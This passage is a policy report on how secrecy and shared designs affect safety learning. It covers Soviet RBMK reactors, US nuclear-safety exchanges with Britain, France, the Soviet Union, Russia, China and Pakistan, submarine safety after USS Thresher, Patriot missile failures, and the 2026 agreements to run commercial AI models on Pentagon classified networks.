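By April 1986, 15 RBMKs were running at the five stations. They all shared the same basic design, so a flaw in it could affect every one of them, whereas a local mistake, such as a badly installed valve, may affect only one plant. Suppose, for illustration, that the conditions that expose a design flaw occur independently about once in 50 years at each reactor. Over ten years, they would have an 18% chance of occurring at any given reactor and a 95% chance of occurring at one or more of the 15. Most operators would see nothing wrong and reasonably conclude that the design was safe, even though it was almost certain to fail at one of the reactors.

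When plants share a design, each failure report is more valuable, because operators at the other plants can use it to prevent the same failure. The designer also has a stronger motive to hide the failure, since admitting a flaw may mean repairing or shutting down every plant. In the Soviet case, the organisation with the most to lose from admitting the flaws also controlled what the operators learned about them. Both effects of a shared design also arise when one AI model serves civilian and classified users.

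## Sharing weapon safety methods with allies and rivals

The Soviet weapons ministry withheld safety information from power stations in its own country. Deciding whether to share a safety lesson is harder when the people who need it work on another country's weapons. A government may gain from making even an enemy's weapons safer, because an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion abroad could spread fallout across borders or look like the start of an attack.

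Safety devices are deep inside a weapon, so an engineer who explains them fully may also reveal how the weapon works or how to disable it. A country that trusts its weapons more may also deploy them more freely. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, for American weapons in allied countries. The locks made it easier to justify keeping the weapons there.

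The United States dealt with this dilemma very differently from one country to another.

| Country | What the United States shared | How | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 1958 | Weapon designs, materials and safety knowledge | Exchanges under a treaty | Comparatively little |
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of coded locks | Public discussion | Engineering details |
| France, from the early 1970s | Safety procedures, test methods and hints about warheads | Technical meetings | Warhead designs |
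| Russia, from 1994 | Unclassified methods for warhead safety and security | Meetings between weapons scientists | Classified design information |
| China, from the 1990s | Civil nuclear safety and protection of nuclear materials | Laboratory contacts and a training centre | Coded locks |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Security equipment and training | Secret government aid | Coded locks |

### Britain and the 1958 agreement

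British scientists worked on the wartime bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. Britain built its own weapons, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958, according to a UK government factsheet. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow exchanges of weapon information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. Such an ally already knew much of what the United States wanted to protect, so sharing revealed less. The condition also meant that a new nuclear power would get no help in its first years, when its engineers had the least experience.

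The United States and the United Kingdom signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It lets them exchange nuclear materials, equipment and classified information, and the Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive agreement of its kind that the United States has. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* credits the exchanges with improving each country's understanding of the safety, security and effectiveness of its weapons. Engineers can discuss the warhead itself, so they can share a safety lesson without separating it from the design.

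Britain gave up some of its independence for this access. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) describes a 1987 memo warning the British defence secretary about growing reliance on the United States for some non-operational parts of the nuclear programme. A 2024 amendment nevertheless removed the end date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

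### France and "negative guidance"

The United States agreed in 1961 to exchange some classified military information with France but suspended the arrangement in 1966 after President Charles de Gaulle pulled French forces out of NATO's military command. President Nixon's administration revived cooperation in the early 1970s. Nixon could not stop the French nuclear programme and preferred to have some influence over it, according to the French researcher Bruno Tertrais in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*.

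Nuclear safety was one of the first subjects of such sharing. In 1971 John Foster, then the Pentagon's head of research and later a member of the Drell panel, sent a French official a list of procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss. The terms, which Rogers (1971) passed on in *Military Relations with France*, excluded both Restricted Data and "Formerly Restricted Data". The latter mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still secret despite its name. The following May, Handyside (1972), in *Status Report on Proposed Nuclear Safety Talks with the French*, gave a slightly looser limit, which ruled out only Restricted Data that the French did not already have. Handyside was briefing a British diplomat, and noted that the French did not know the British were hearing about the talks.

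Americans also helped France with warheads without handing over designs. French scientists described their ideas, and the Americans indicated whether the French were on the right track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed this practice, known as negative guidance, in *The Covert French Connection* (1989). An account on History News Network compares it to the game of 20 questions.

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so k answers can pick out one option among 2ᵏ. Twenty answers are enough for about a million options. Real technical discussions are much less efficient, but a series of small hints can still add up to a large disclosure. Yes-or-no questioning can only pick out an idea that the questioners have already thought of. This fits Tertrais's judgement that, as far as the public record shows, Washington never gave France a warhead design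 or anything similar that France could not have developed alone.

Accounts differ on whether negative guidance was legal. Ullman thought the cooperation had almost certainly broken American law. President George H. W. Bush's administration replied that it had always complied with the Atomic Energy Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Tertrais thinks the United States may have violated the spirit of the law and sometimes the letter. In 1985 the two countries amended their 1961 agreement to cover classified information on nuclear safety, security and reliability, which gave the exchanges a stronger legal basis.

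In early 1975 France sent a long list of requests, including help with warhead design and permission to test French devices in Nevada. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told President Ford that both would need approval from Congress and advised against pursuing them. Ford agreed to help France test underground. Kissinger's directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, allowed the United States to share information classified up to Secret, but no Restricted Data, on instruments and on containing explosions.

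Ford's decision shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. Underground testing would spare other countries the fallout from French atmospheric tests. But the directive also stated that the information would improve the "efficacy" of the French test programme, which France needed to develop new warheads. The United States accepted this improvement in order to prevent the fallout.

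Political disputes affected even the safety talks. In March 1974, after a clash with France at an energy conference in Washington, the Pentagon planned to freeze or slow both missile assistance and the nuclear safety programme, according to document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. A military aide noted that French political leaders did not consider the work on safety and warhead handling "particularly valuable". If so, suspending it would have put little pressure on France and might have left French weapons less safe. In February 1975 Kissinger still wanted to "dribble this out", referring to the whole nuclear cooperation programme, to keep leverage over Paris.

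### Coded locks and the Soviet Union

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links at a public conference in Michigan. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks, since a rogue officer in either country could start a war.

A weapon's code lock blocks part of the arming system until someone enters the right code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief who could try one every 30 seconds would need at most about 83 hours. Later American locks therefore limited the number of wrong attempts, and designers built them into the weapon in ways that made them harder to bypass. Telling a rival that such locks exist gives away neither the codes nor a way around them, but explaining how a modern lock connects to the rest of a warhead could reveal a great deal.

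*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this case as a precedent for sharing safety technology. It attributes the American decision to a clear common interest and to the simplicity of early PALs, which Americans could explain without exposing sensitive weapons information. The disclosure's effect on Soviet practice is harder to determine, because Soviet leaders had their own strong reasons to keep central control over warheads and might have developed locks anyway.

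### Russia, China and Pakistan

American and Soviet weapons scientists began working together before the Cold War ended. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods of checking treaty compliance. The directors of the main weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement on exchanging technical information about warhead safety and security, which let weapons scientists discuss unclassified methods. Similar contacts led to the joint record of criticality accidents.

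The United States also gave Russia armoured blankets to cover warheads, and equipment to improve the railway wagons that carried them. Such help makes transport safer without requiring either side to explain what is inside the warheads.

American nuclear cooperation with China has mostly stayed outside the weapons programme. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces it to the political opening of the early 1970s, after which the two countries worked together on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories had some direct contact, but the United States did not share its coded locks. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which made further contact politically very difficult.

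Later work concentrated on keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, summarise a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. In 2016 the US and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says their official cooperation has since broken down. NTI and two Chinese organisations still brought experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026.

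With Pakistan, the immediate worry was that terrorists or rebellious officers might seize a weapon. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 on helping Pakistan secure its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. The Bush administration considered sharing permissive action links (PALs) but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials were also wary of American parts, which they suspected might contain a hidden "kill switch".

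### Ding's explanation and its rivals

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a general explanation of decisions about sharing safety methods in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares American policy towards the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Ding argues that these decisions depend partly on how complex the safety technology is. A foreign engineer who hears about a simple coded lock can probably design one, so a public speech is enough to share the idea. Sharing a complex system also requires passing on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that experts cannot fully write down and others learn by working with them.

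Anyone can read, for example, that the weak link in Sandia's design must fail before the strong links do, but making that happen in a particular warhead takes experience of how its materials behave in a fire and which tests to trust. A visiting expert may need to learn about the foreign warhead, and may reveal something about American ones when answering questions. Each side therefore needs some trust in the other's people, which Ding thinks scientists can build through repeated personal contact. Scientists had begun to build that trust in Russia before the 1994 agreement.

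The Soviet case supports this argument best. An American official offered safety advice to Moscow two months after the Cuban crisis, which suggests that political hostility alone does not determine whether states share safety methods. He could do so partly because the lock was simple. However, he gave the advice in a speech, which needed no agreement from the Soviet government and was therefore much easier than a joint programme.

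The other three cases fit several explanations equally well. Russia had closer scientific contacts than China or Pakistan, but it also had better relations with Washington at the time. Pakistan had weak ties with American weapons scientists and also faced a legal barrier, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, and forbids them to help any other country make nuclear weapons. Tertrais cites India's position outside the treaty as one reason India could not expect the help that France received.

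Britain and France, which Ding's comparison leaves out, help separate these explanations. The law clearly limited what Americans could tell the French about warheads, but its effect depended on politics. Congress changed the law for Britain in 1958, and Nixon's officials found a way around it for France. Politics also interrupted existing cooperation with France in 1966 and 1974 and with China after 1999. Personal contact is therefore probably necessary for sharing complex safety technology, but governments can end it at any time for unrelated reasons.

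### Which AI safety methods could rivals share?

American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

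Bucknall and colleagues examined how cooperation on safety research could backfire. It might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than the country cooperating with it, expose national secrets, or give a partner the chance to sabotage shared systems. They considered how these risks apply to four areas of research.

| Area | Easier to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
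| Verification | Methods for confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspections that reveal a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices for national security |
| Infrastructure | General software for running tests | Computing clusters that a partner could use to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests of hacking ability, and techniques for getting the best performance from a model |

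"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" concludes that verification and protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification checks an existing claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset. An evaluation measures what a model can do, and even the developer may not already know the result.

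Testing for dangerous abilities is especially sensitive, because evaluators need to find the most a model can do. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, can raise its performance. Evaluators found this useful, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival could use newer such techniques to make its own models more capable. Developers could even use a test score alone to see whether they were getting closer to a dangerous ability, much as American comments helped French weapon designers.

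Verification also has risks, because a partner might hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Publication makes sense because a good checking method should still work when everyone knows how it is made.

Specialists disagree about how far safety can be separated from capability. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, August 2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI had organised with the University of California, Berkeley. It described model safety and model performance as separate lines of research, so that states could cooperate on the first while restricting the second. Its proposals included sharing incidents and evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious, because some safety techniques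 also make models more useful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In a military system, a technique that makes a model follow orders more reliably might also make commanders readier to use it.

A more basic difficulty, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, is that no physical measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers are trying to understand AI models by examining their internal workings, but these methods do not yet give results that experts everywhere would accept.

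Both papers can be right about verification, because working on it together may expose few secrets even though researchers do not yet have methods good enough to support a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Joint research on verification could also let scientists from rival countries get to know one another, as the 1988 nuclear experiment did.

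Tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle to sharing safety methods for AI than for warheads. A researcher can publish a testing program online, and a rival can run it the same day without meeting its author. General tools are therefore easy to share, but nobody can take them back if relations worsen. Adapting a safety method to a secret military model would still take practical experience, and outside experts might need more access than the model's owner would be willing to give.

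Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of different kinds of cooperation, but not how much each would improve safety. Governments can safely share a common definition of an AI incident, but it would prevent few accidents unless they also exchanged reports of what had gone wrong. They may be especially reluctant to reveal the methods that would help a rival most.

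## How closed military programmes learned from submarine, aircraft and missile failures

The American submarine force is the best evidence that closed programmes can learn well, though the nuclear cases might suggest otherwise. The US Navy kept most records of its worst submarine disaster from the public for 57 years, but it has never lost a submarine certified under the safety programme it set up in response. Military flying and the Army's Patriot air defence system, which are also partly closed, have had more mixed results.

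### The loss of USS Thresher

The nuclear submarine Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the first of a new class and could dive to about 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as earlier post-war American submarines, according to a volunteer research team's analysis for the U.S. Naval Institute.

A Navy court of inquiry never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked the flow.

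The Navy had some warning about the joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 joints that it had not otherwise worked on, and 14% were substandard. If those joints were typical, the number of substandard joints on the submarine was about

0.14 × 3,000 = 420.

Even allowing for the small sample, the figure would probably be between about 250 and 590. The shipyard stopped testing to avoid delaying the submarine. Many senior officers believed that a joint that had survived more than 40 trips to full depth must be sound. They knew about the test results, so secrecy does not explain their decision.

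Other useful knowledge had not reached the crew. Thresher ran its reactor's coolant pumps at fast speed during the dive, in case it needed to accelerate towards the surface. At slow speed, the pumps used less electricity and could keep running on battery power, which might have prevented the reactor from shutting down. The submarine force did not receive advice to use slow speed until the court of inquiry recommended it. Naval engineers had also developed a way to use a reactor's remaining heat for a few minutes of emergency propulsion after a shutdown. At least one other submarine reportedly used the procedure, but the Navy had not approved it for general use. The researchers do not blame classification for either gap.

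The court also ordered a long test of the ballast system on Thresher's sister submarine Tinosa. Earlier tests had lasted only a few seconds at shallow depth. In the longer test, ice formed on strainers in the air pipes and repeatedly blocked the flow. The Navy could find an important part of the explanation without outside help once somebody had the authority to order a realistic test.

### How SUBSAFE works

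The Navy created its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) less than two months after the disaster. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure that the crew can surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact about quality that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. Examples include a signed weld record and a pressure-test result. Without such evidence, the Navy does not certify the work, however well the shipyard did it. Thresher's records had been so poor that the court had difficulty working out which joints the shipyard had pressure-tested.

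Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, a book on safety engineering, describes how SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups:

- Programme managers control cost and schedule, but can choose only among designs that the technical authority has approved.
- The technical authority sets engineering standards and decides which designs are acceptable.
- The safety and quality office audits everyone's work and can challenge both of the other groups.

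Each group can stop a certification until the others resolve its concern, so a manager worried about delay cannot waive a requirement alone. This addresses the schedule pressure that kept the shipyard from testing more of Thresher's joints.

SUBSAFE sites also share lessons with each other. A shipyard or crew must report a significant breach of the requirements to headquarters within 24 hours, with a preliminary explanation. Reports of serious problems in construction and repair go to every organisation responsible for SUBSAFE work. An audit team usually has 20 to 30 people, and about 80% of them come from other SUBSAFE sites. They help the site under audit and take useful ideas back to their own sites. The Navy tells auditors to look for ways to make submarines safer, not for individuals to blame.

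About 40,000 people work in the programme, many of them for private contractors. It is closed to the public but large enough to pool a great deal of experience. A shipyard worker on one coast can learn from a bad weld on the other, whereas Sandia's engineers often could not learn from the Air Force's nuclear accidents.

The Navy began audits in 1963 but created the independent safety and quality office only in 1985. Auditors and a senior review group then found that years of success had made staff complacent, and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. Before 1986, audits covered individual submarines but not the organisations that built and managed them. The Navy then started auditing every level, including its own headquarters.

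### How much safer submarines became

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Leveson counts 15. That average exaggerates the danger just before SUBSAFE, because many of the losses came before 1945. On Leveson's list, the Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher, between 1945 and 1963, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost nine or ten more by 2021, but it lost one, USS Scorpion, in May 1968.

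The submarine Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified when it was lost. The Navy had shortened its overhaul to return it to service quickly, putting off the required inspections and changes. Leveson reports that SUBSAFE's standards had made some parts scarce, which increased the pressure to postpone this work. However, she also reports that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes probably exploded inside the hull, and Sullivan said that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The loss is therefore weak evidence for or against SUBSAFE's effectiveness.

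The crash of USS San Francisco in January 2005 was a better test. The submarine ran head-on into an underwater mountain, and one crew member died. The bow was badly damaged, but no water entered the pressure hull, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The Navy's experience and technology also improved over these decades, so not all the credit belongs to SUBSAFE. The programme also relies on signed documents, which are unreliable if the tests behind them are. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that Elaine Thomas, who directed metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of submarine steel. The fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines. Navy audits evidently missed it, and it came to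 light in 2017 when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. The Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the risk from the steel. An outside laboratory repeating a few tests might have caught the fraud much sooner.

### What the closed Thresher records cost

The public had some information about the disaster because Navy officials testified to Congress in 1963 and 1964. But before a lawsuit forced more releases, the public could read only 19 of the more than 1,700 pages of testimony from the court of inquiry, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2020).

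The Navy began reviewing the records for release in April 1998. In February 2012, after declassifying as much as 75% of them, it decided against publishing them and told people to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act. James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, filed a request in April 2019, received nothing and sued in July (Eatinger, 2020, *Fifty-Seven Years Later*). In February 2020 a federal judge ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month. Bryant recalled that the judge thought the government was being overly cautious (The Day, *Federal judge rules that Navy must release documents related to the sinking*).

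The U.S. Navy released the first Thresher documents on 23 September 2020. *Department of Navy Releases Records Related to Loss of USS Thresher* (2020) defended the remaining restrictions as protecting military systems and the privacy of the crew's families. The Navy has a good reason to hide how deep a submarine can dive, since an enemy could use the figure to design or set its weapons, but that reason is weaker for decades-old testimony about training and pipe repairs. The Navy also removed Thresher's test depth from the new releases, although earlier declassified documents had indicated it.

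After about 3,000 pages had come out, Bryant told the Associated Press that he had found "no coverup", as The Independent's *Skipper* (2021) reported. The documents showed that the Navy's procedures had not kept up with its technology. The secrecy had therefore hidden no great scandal, but for decades it had kept families and historians from checking that for themselves.

Secrecy also made teaching harder inside the Navy, because the programme shared its conclusions much more widely than the evidence behind them. SUBSAFE staff attend annual training that includes a video about Thresher and a recording of a submarine hull collapsing, so the disaster was hard to forget. But Bryant said in USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that safety instructors could now take the documents home and use them in class, and that engineering students could study them too.

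### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot batteries use radar to find aircraft and missiles and fire interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

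The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started. To predict where a missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds. In binary, the number 0.1 has endless digits, and the computer had room for only 24, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth of a second. After 100 hours, the error was

100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar checked only the range gate, a small area around the predicted position. GAO calculated that the range gate was off by 687 metres, so the radar looked in the wrong place.

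Israel also operated Patriots, and its commanders attached data recorders to them. American commanders had access to similar recorders but feared that they might cause a shutdown. The Israeli data gave the Army two weeks' warning:

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the range gate shifts by 20% after eight hours |
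| 16 | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours |
| 25 | The Dhahran battery, which has been running for over 100 hours, misses the Scud |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

The shift grew steadily with time, so the Israeli figure implied a 50% shift after about 20 hours, enough for the system to lose its target. Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long, because its designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place. Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so a message telling crews to restart every eight hours could have protected Dhahran until the software arrived.

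Officials said the software took ten days to arrive after its release because wartime transport was difficult to arrange. The warning was vague for a different reason, a mistaken belief about how crews used the equipment. GAO's account does not suggest that classification caused either problem. Although the most useful lesson did not reach the crew, parts of the closed system learned quickly. An ally passed on the evidence, engineers corrected the error within five days, and the Army updated Patriot software six times during the conflict.

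The Army left the Gulf War too confident in its Patriot missile system. The Patriot's project manager claimed it had succeeded against 70% of Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two of the main documents behind the claim did not support it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this self-congratulation led to complacency about letting the Patriot fire automatically.

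### The friendly-fire deaths of 2003

Hawley had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s and considered its automatic mode too "brittle" for crowded skies, because the computer could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In 1992 he wrote a paper about the risks and raised them with the people who designed the system and its training, but they did not change their approach.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer used very broad criteria for recognising such missiles,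 rather than ones based on the known Iraqi threat. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered the battery's signal, had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery did not have the codes for a simpler backup signal. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about the aircraft around them.

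Within days of the first accident, Army commanders began keeping launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a battery fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired as soon as its launcher was ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. The new procedure had not made clear to everyone what the computer would do once a launcher was ready.

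A panel of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. As with the 1990 review of nuclear weapon safety, the panel published an unclassified account and kept the full report secret. It praised the Patriot's performance against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so batteries may have had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes in two million chances.

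The panel found that the standard identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It was "puzzled" that the problem had never gained enough support to be fixed permanently. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said that tests had revealed related communications problems in the early 1990s. The panel also thought crews had learned to trust the software too readily, and recommended giving them more control.

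The evidence points to different obstacles for each problem:

| Problem | What delayed a remedy | Evidence that secrecy contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock error, 1991 | Slow transport and a vague warning | None in GAO's account |
| Missing communications equipment, 2003 | The equipment was still in transit | None in the British account |
| Unreliable identification, early 1990s to 2003 | Low priority | Unclear |
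| Trust in automatic mode, 1992 to 2003 | Overconfidence and poor training | Weak, because Hawley had warned the responsible people |

Secrecy may have mattered in ways that outsiders cannot check. For example, the Defense Science Board lists a briefing on a "Ban on Data In and Out of Theater", but its public summary does not explain whether the ban affected the accidents. In July 2003 the Army was still withholding details of the causes from the public, but one of its own organisations had already circulated a briefing on the lessons, so soldiers got practical advice before the official investigations had finished.

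In early 2004 the Army's head of air defence artillery asked for a study of how crews worked with the system, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Hawley later wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that the Army was slowly moving away from fully automatic operation.

### Why the military investigates a crash twice

After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the headquarters officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand could also discourage other officers from admitting misunderstandings, which designers and trainers need to know about.

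American military aviation separates safety investigations from blame. After a serious crash, the service normally holds a safety investigation to find the cause and prevent another accident. Safety privilege protects what witnesses tell these investigators, and the service can send the lessons to other units that fly similar aircraft. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. Its investigators can use physical evidence from the safety investigation, such as wreckage and flight data, but must question witnesses again.

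Courts have accepted this arrangement. In Machin v. Zuckert (1963), a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold confidential testimony but not its mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. In United States v. Weber Aircraft (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain such testimony.

The main objection is that families may never see the safety investigators' full explanation, because the privilege covers the board's analysis as well as the testimony. Relatives and journalists may also have no way to find out if the two investigations reach different conclusions or a commander ignores a safety recommendation. Military flying became much safer in the decades after the Second World War, but aircraft, engines and training improved at the same time, so accident rates cannot show whether the privilege is worth this loss of openness.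 Offering confidentiality to people who report AI failures involves the same trade-off.

Britain's handling of the Tornado accident shows that a government can tell the public a lot without releasing everything. The Royal Air Force and the US Army investigated alongside each other and shared information openly. British investigators used the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. They recommended sending their full report to the US Board of Officers and the US Safety Board. Fourteen months after the crash, the Ministry of Defence published a six-page sanitised report that described failings on both sides, including misleading instructions to British aircrew. The ministry writes such summaries for non-technical readers and presents them to Parliament.

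### What SUBSAFE had that the Patriot programme lacked

The US Navy improved submarine safety after the loss of the Thresher in 1963 while keeping most of the evidence about the disaster secret, so public access to that evidence cannot explain the improvement. The Navy used the political support that followed the disaster to give safety officials lasting authority, and people who found a problem with a submarine could stop its certification. By contrast, people who knew that the Patriot missile system's identification system was unreliable could document the problem in one exercise after another, but it remained when the Patriot was used in combat.

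Under SUBSAFE, designers and senior managers also routinely go to sea on a submarine's first trials, which brings them closer to the consequences of their decisions. The Patriot Project Office, by contrast, did not know how long crews in Saudi Arabia were leaving their systems on. The Navy has an easier task in some ways, because a submarine must always keep water out, whereas a Patriot crew has to recognise different threats in every war. SUBSAFE's methods may therefore work less well for software whose uses keep changing.

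A closed group also depends heavily on its own experts because it cannot easily ask outsiders for help. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that staff cuts had made him worry about whether the Navy could keep providing enough technical support and oversight. Outsiders would find it hard to notice such a decline until something went wrong.

Outsiders can still benefit if a programme chooses to share its methods. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes an exchange in late 2002 in which the agency studied SUBSAFE closely. The Navy could explain how it audits a shipyard without revealing how deep its submarines dive. Hawley's lessons about automation took longer to reach other fields. He did not publish his 1992 paper at the time. When he described the Patriot's history publicly in 2017, he wondered whether developers of self-driving cars knew about it or thought it irrelevant to them.

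## Commercial AI models on classified networks

The Navy ordered Thresher and the Army ordered the Patriot for their own use, but the AI models that the Pentagon now puts on classified networks come from companies that sell closely related models to the public. The people who understand a model best mostly work outside those networks, and a single flaw may affect soldiers, businesses and private users at the same time.

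### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover two of the Pentagon's security categories, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Impact Level 6 is for networks that hold Secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a less formal label for networks with more tightly restricted data. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not announce dates or payments.

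Some of these companies, such as OpenAI and Google, develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), while others mainly supply computing power. A failure may therefore involve a model's developer, a cloud provider and the contractor who built the software around the model, and each may hold only part of the evidence.

The military was already using such models heavily. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in its first five months. On classified networks, Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, a system built by the contractor Palantir. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from China's Fudan University, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or more than 340 a day.

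Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said it had been "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Having several suppliers reduces the risk that one flaw will affect every system, as a design flaw in the RBMK reactor threatened every plant that used it. But each model has its own weaknesses. Scientific American reported that operators who had spent months with Claude had learned by trial and error which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Much of that knowledge loses its value when they switch to another model.

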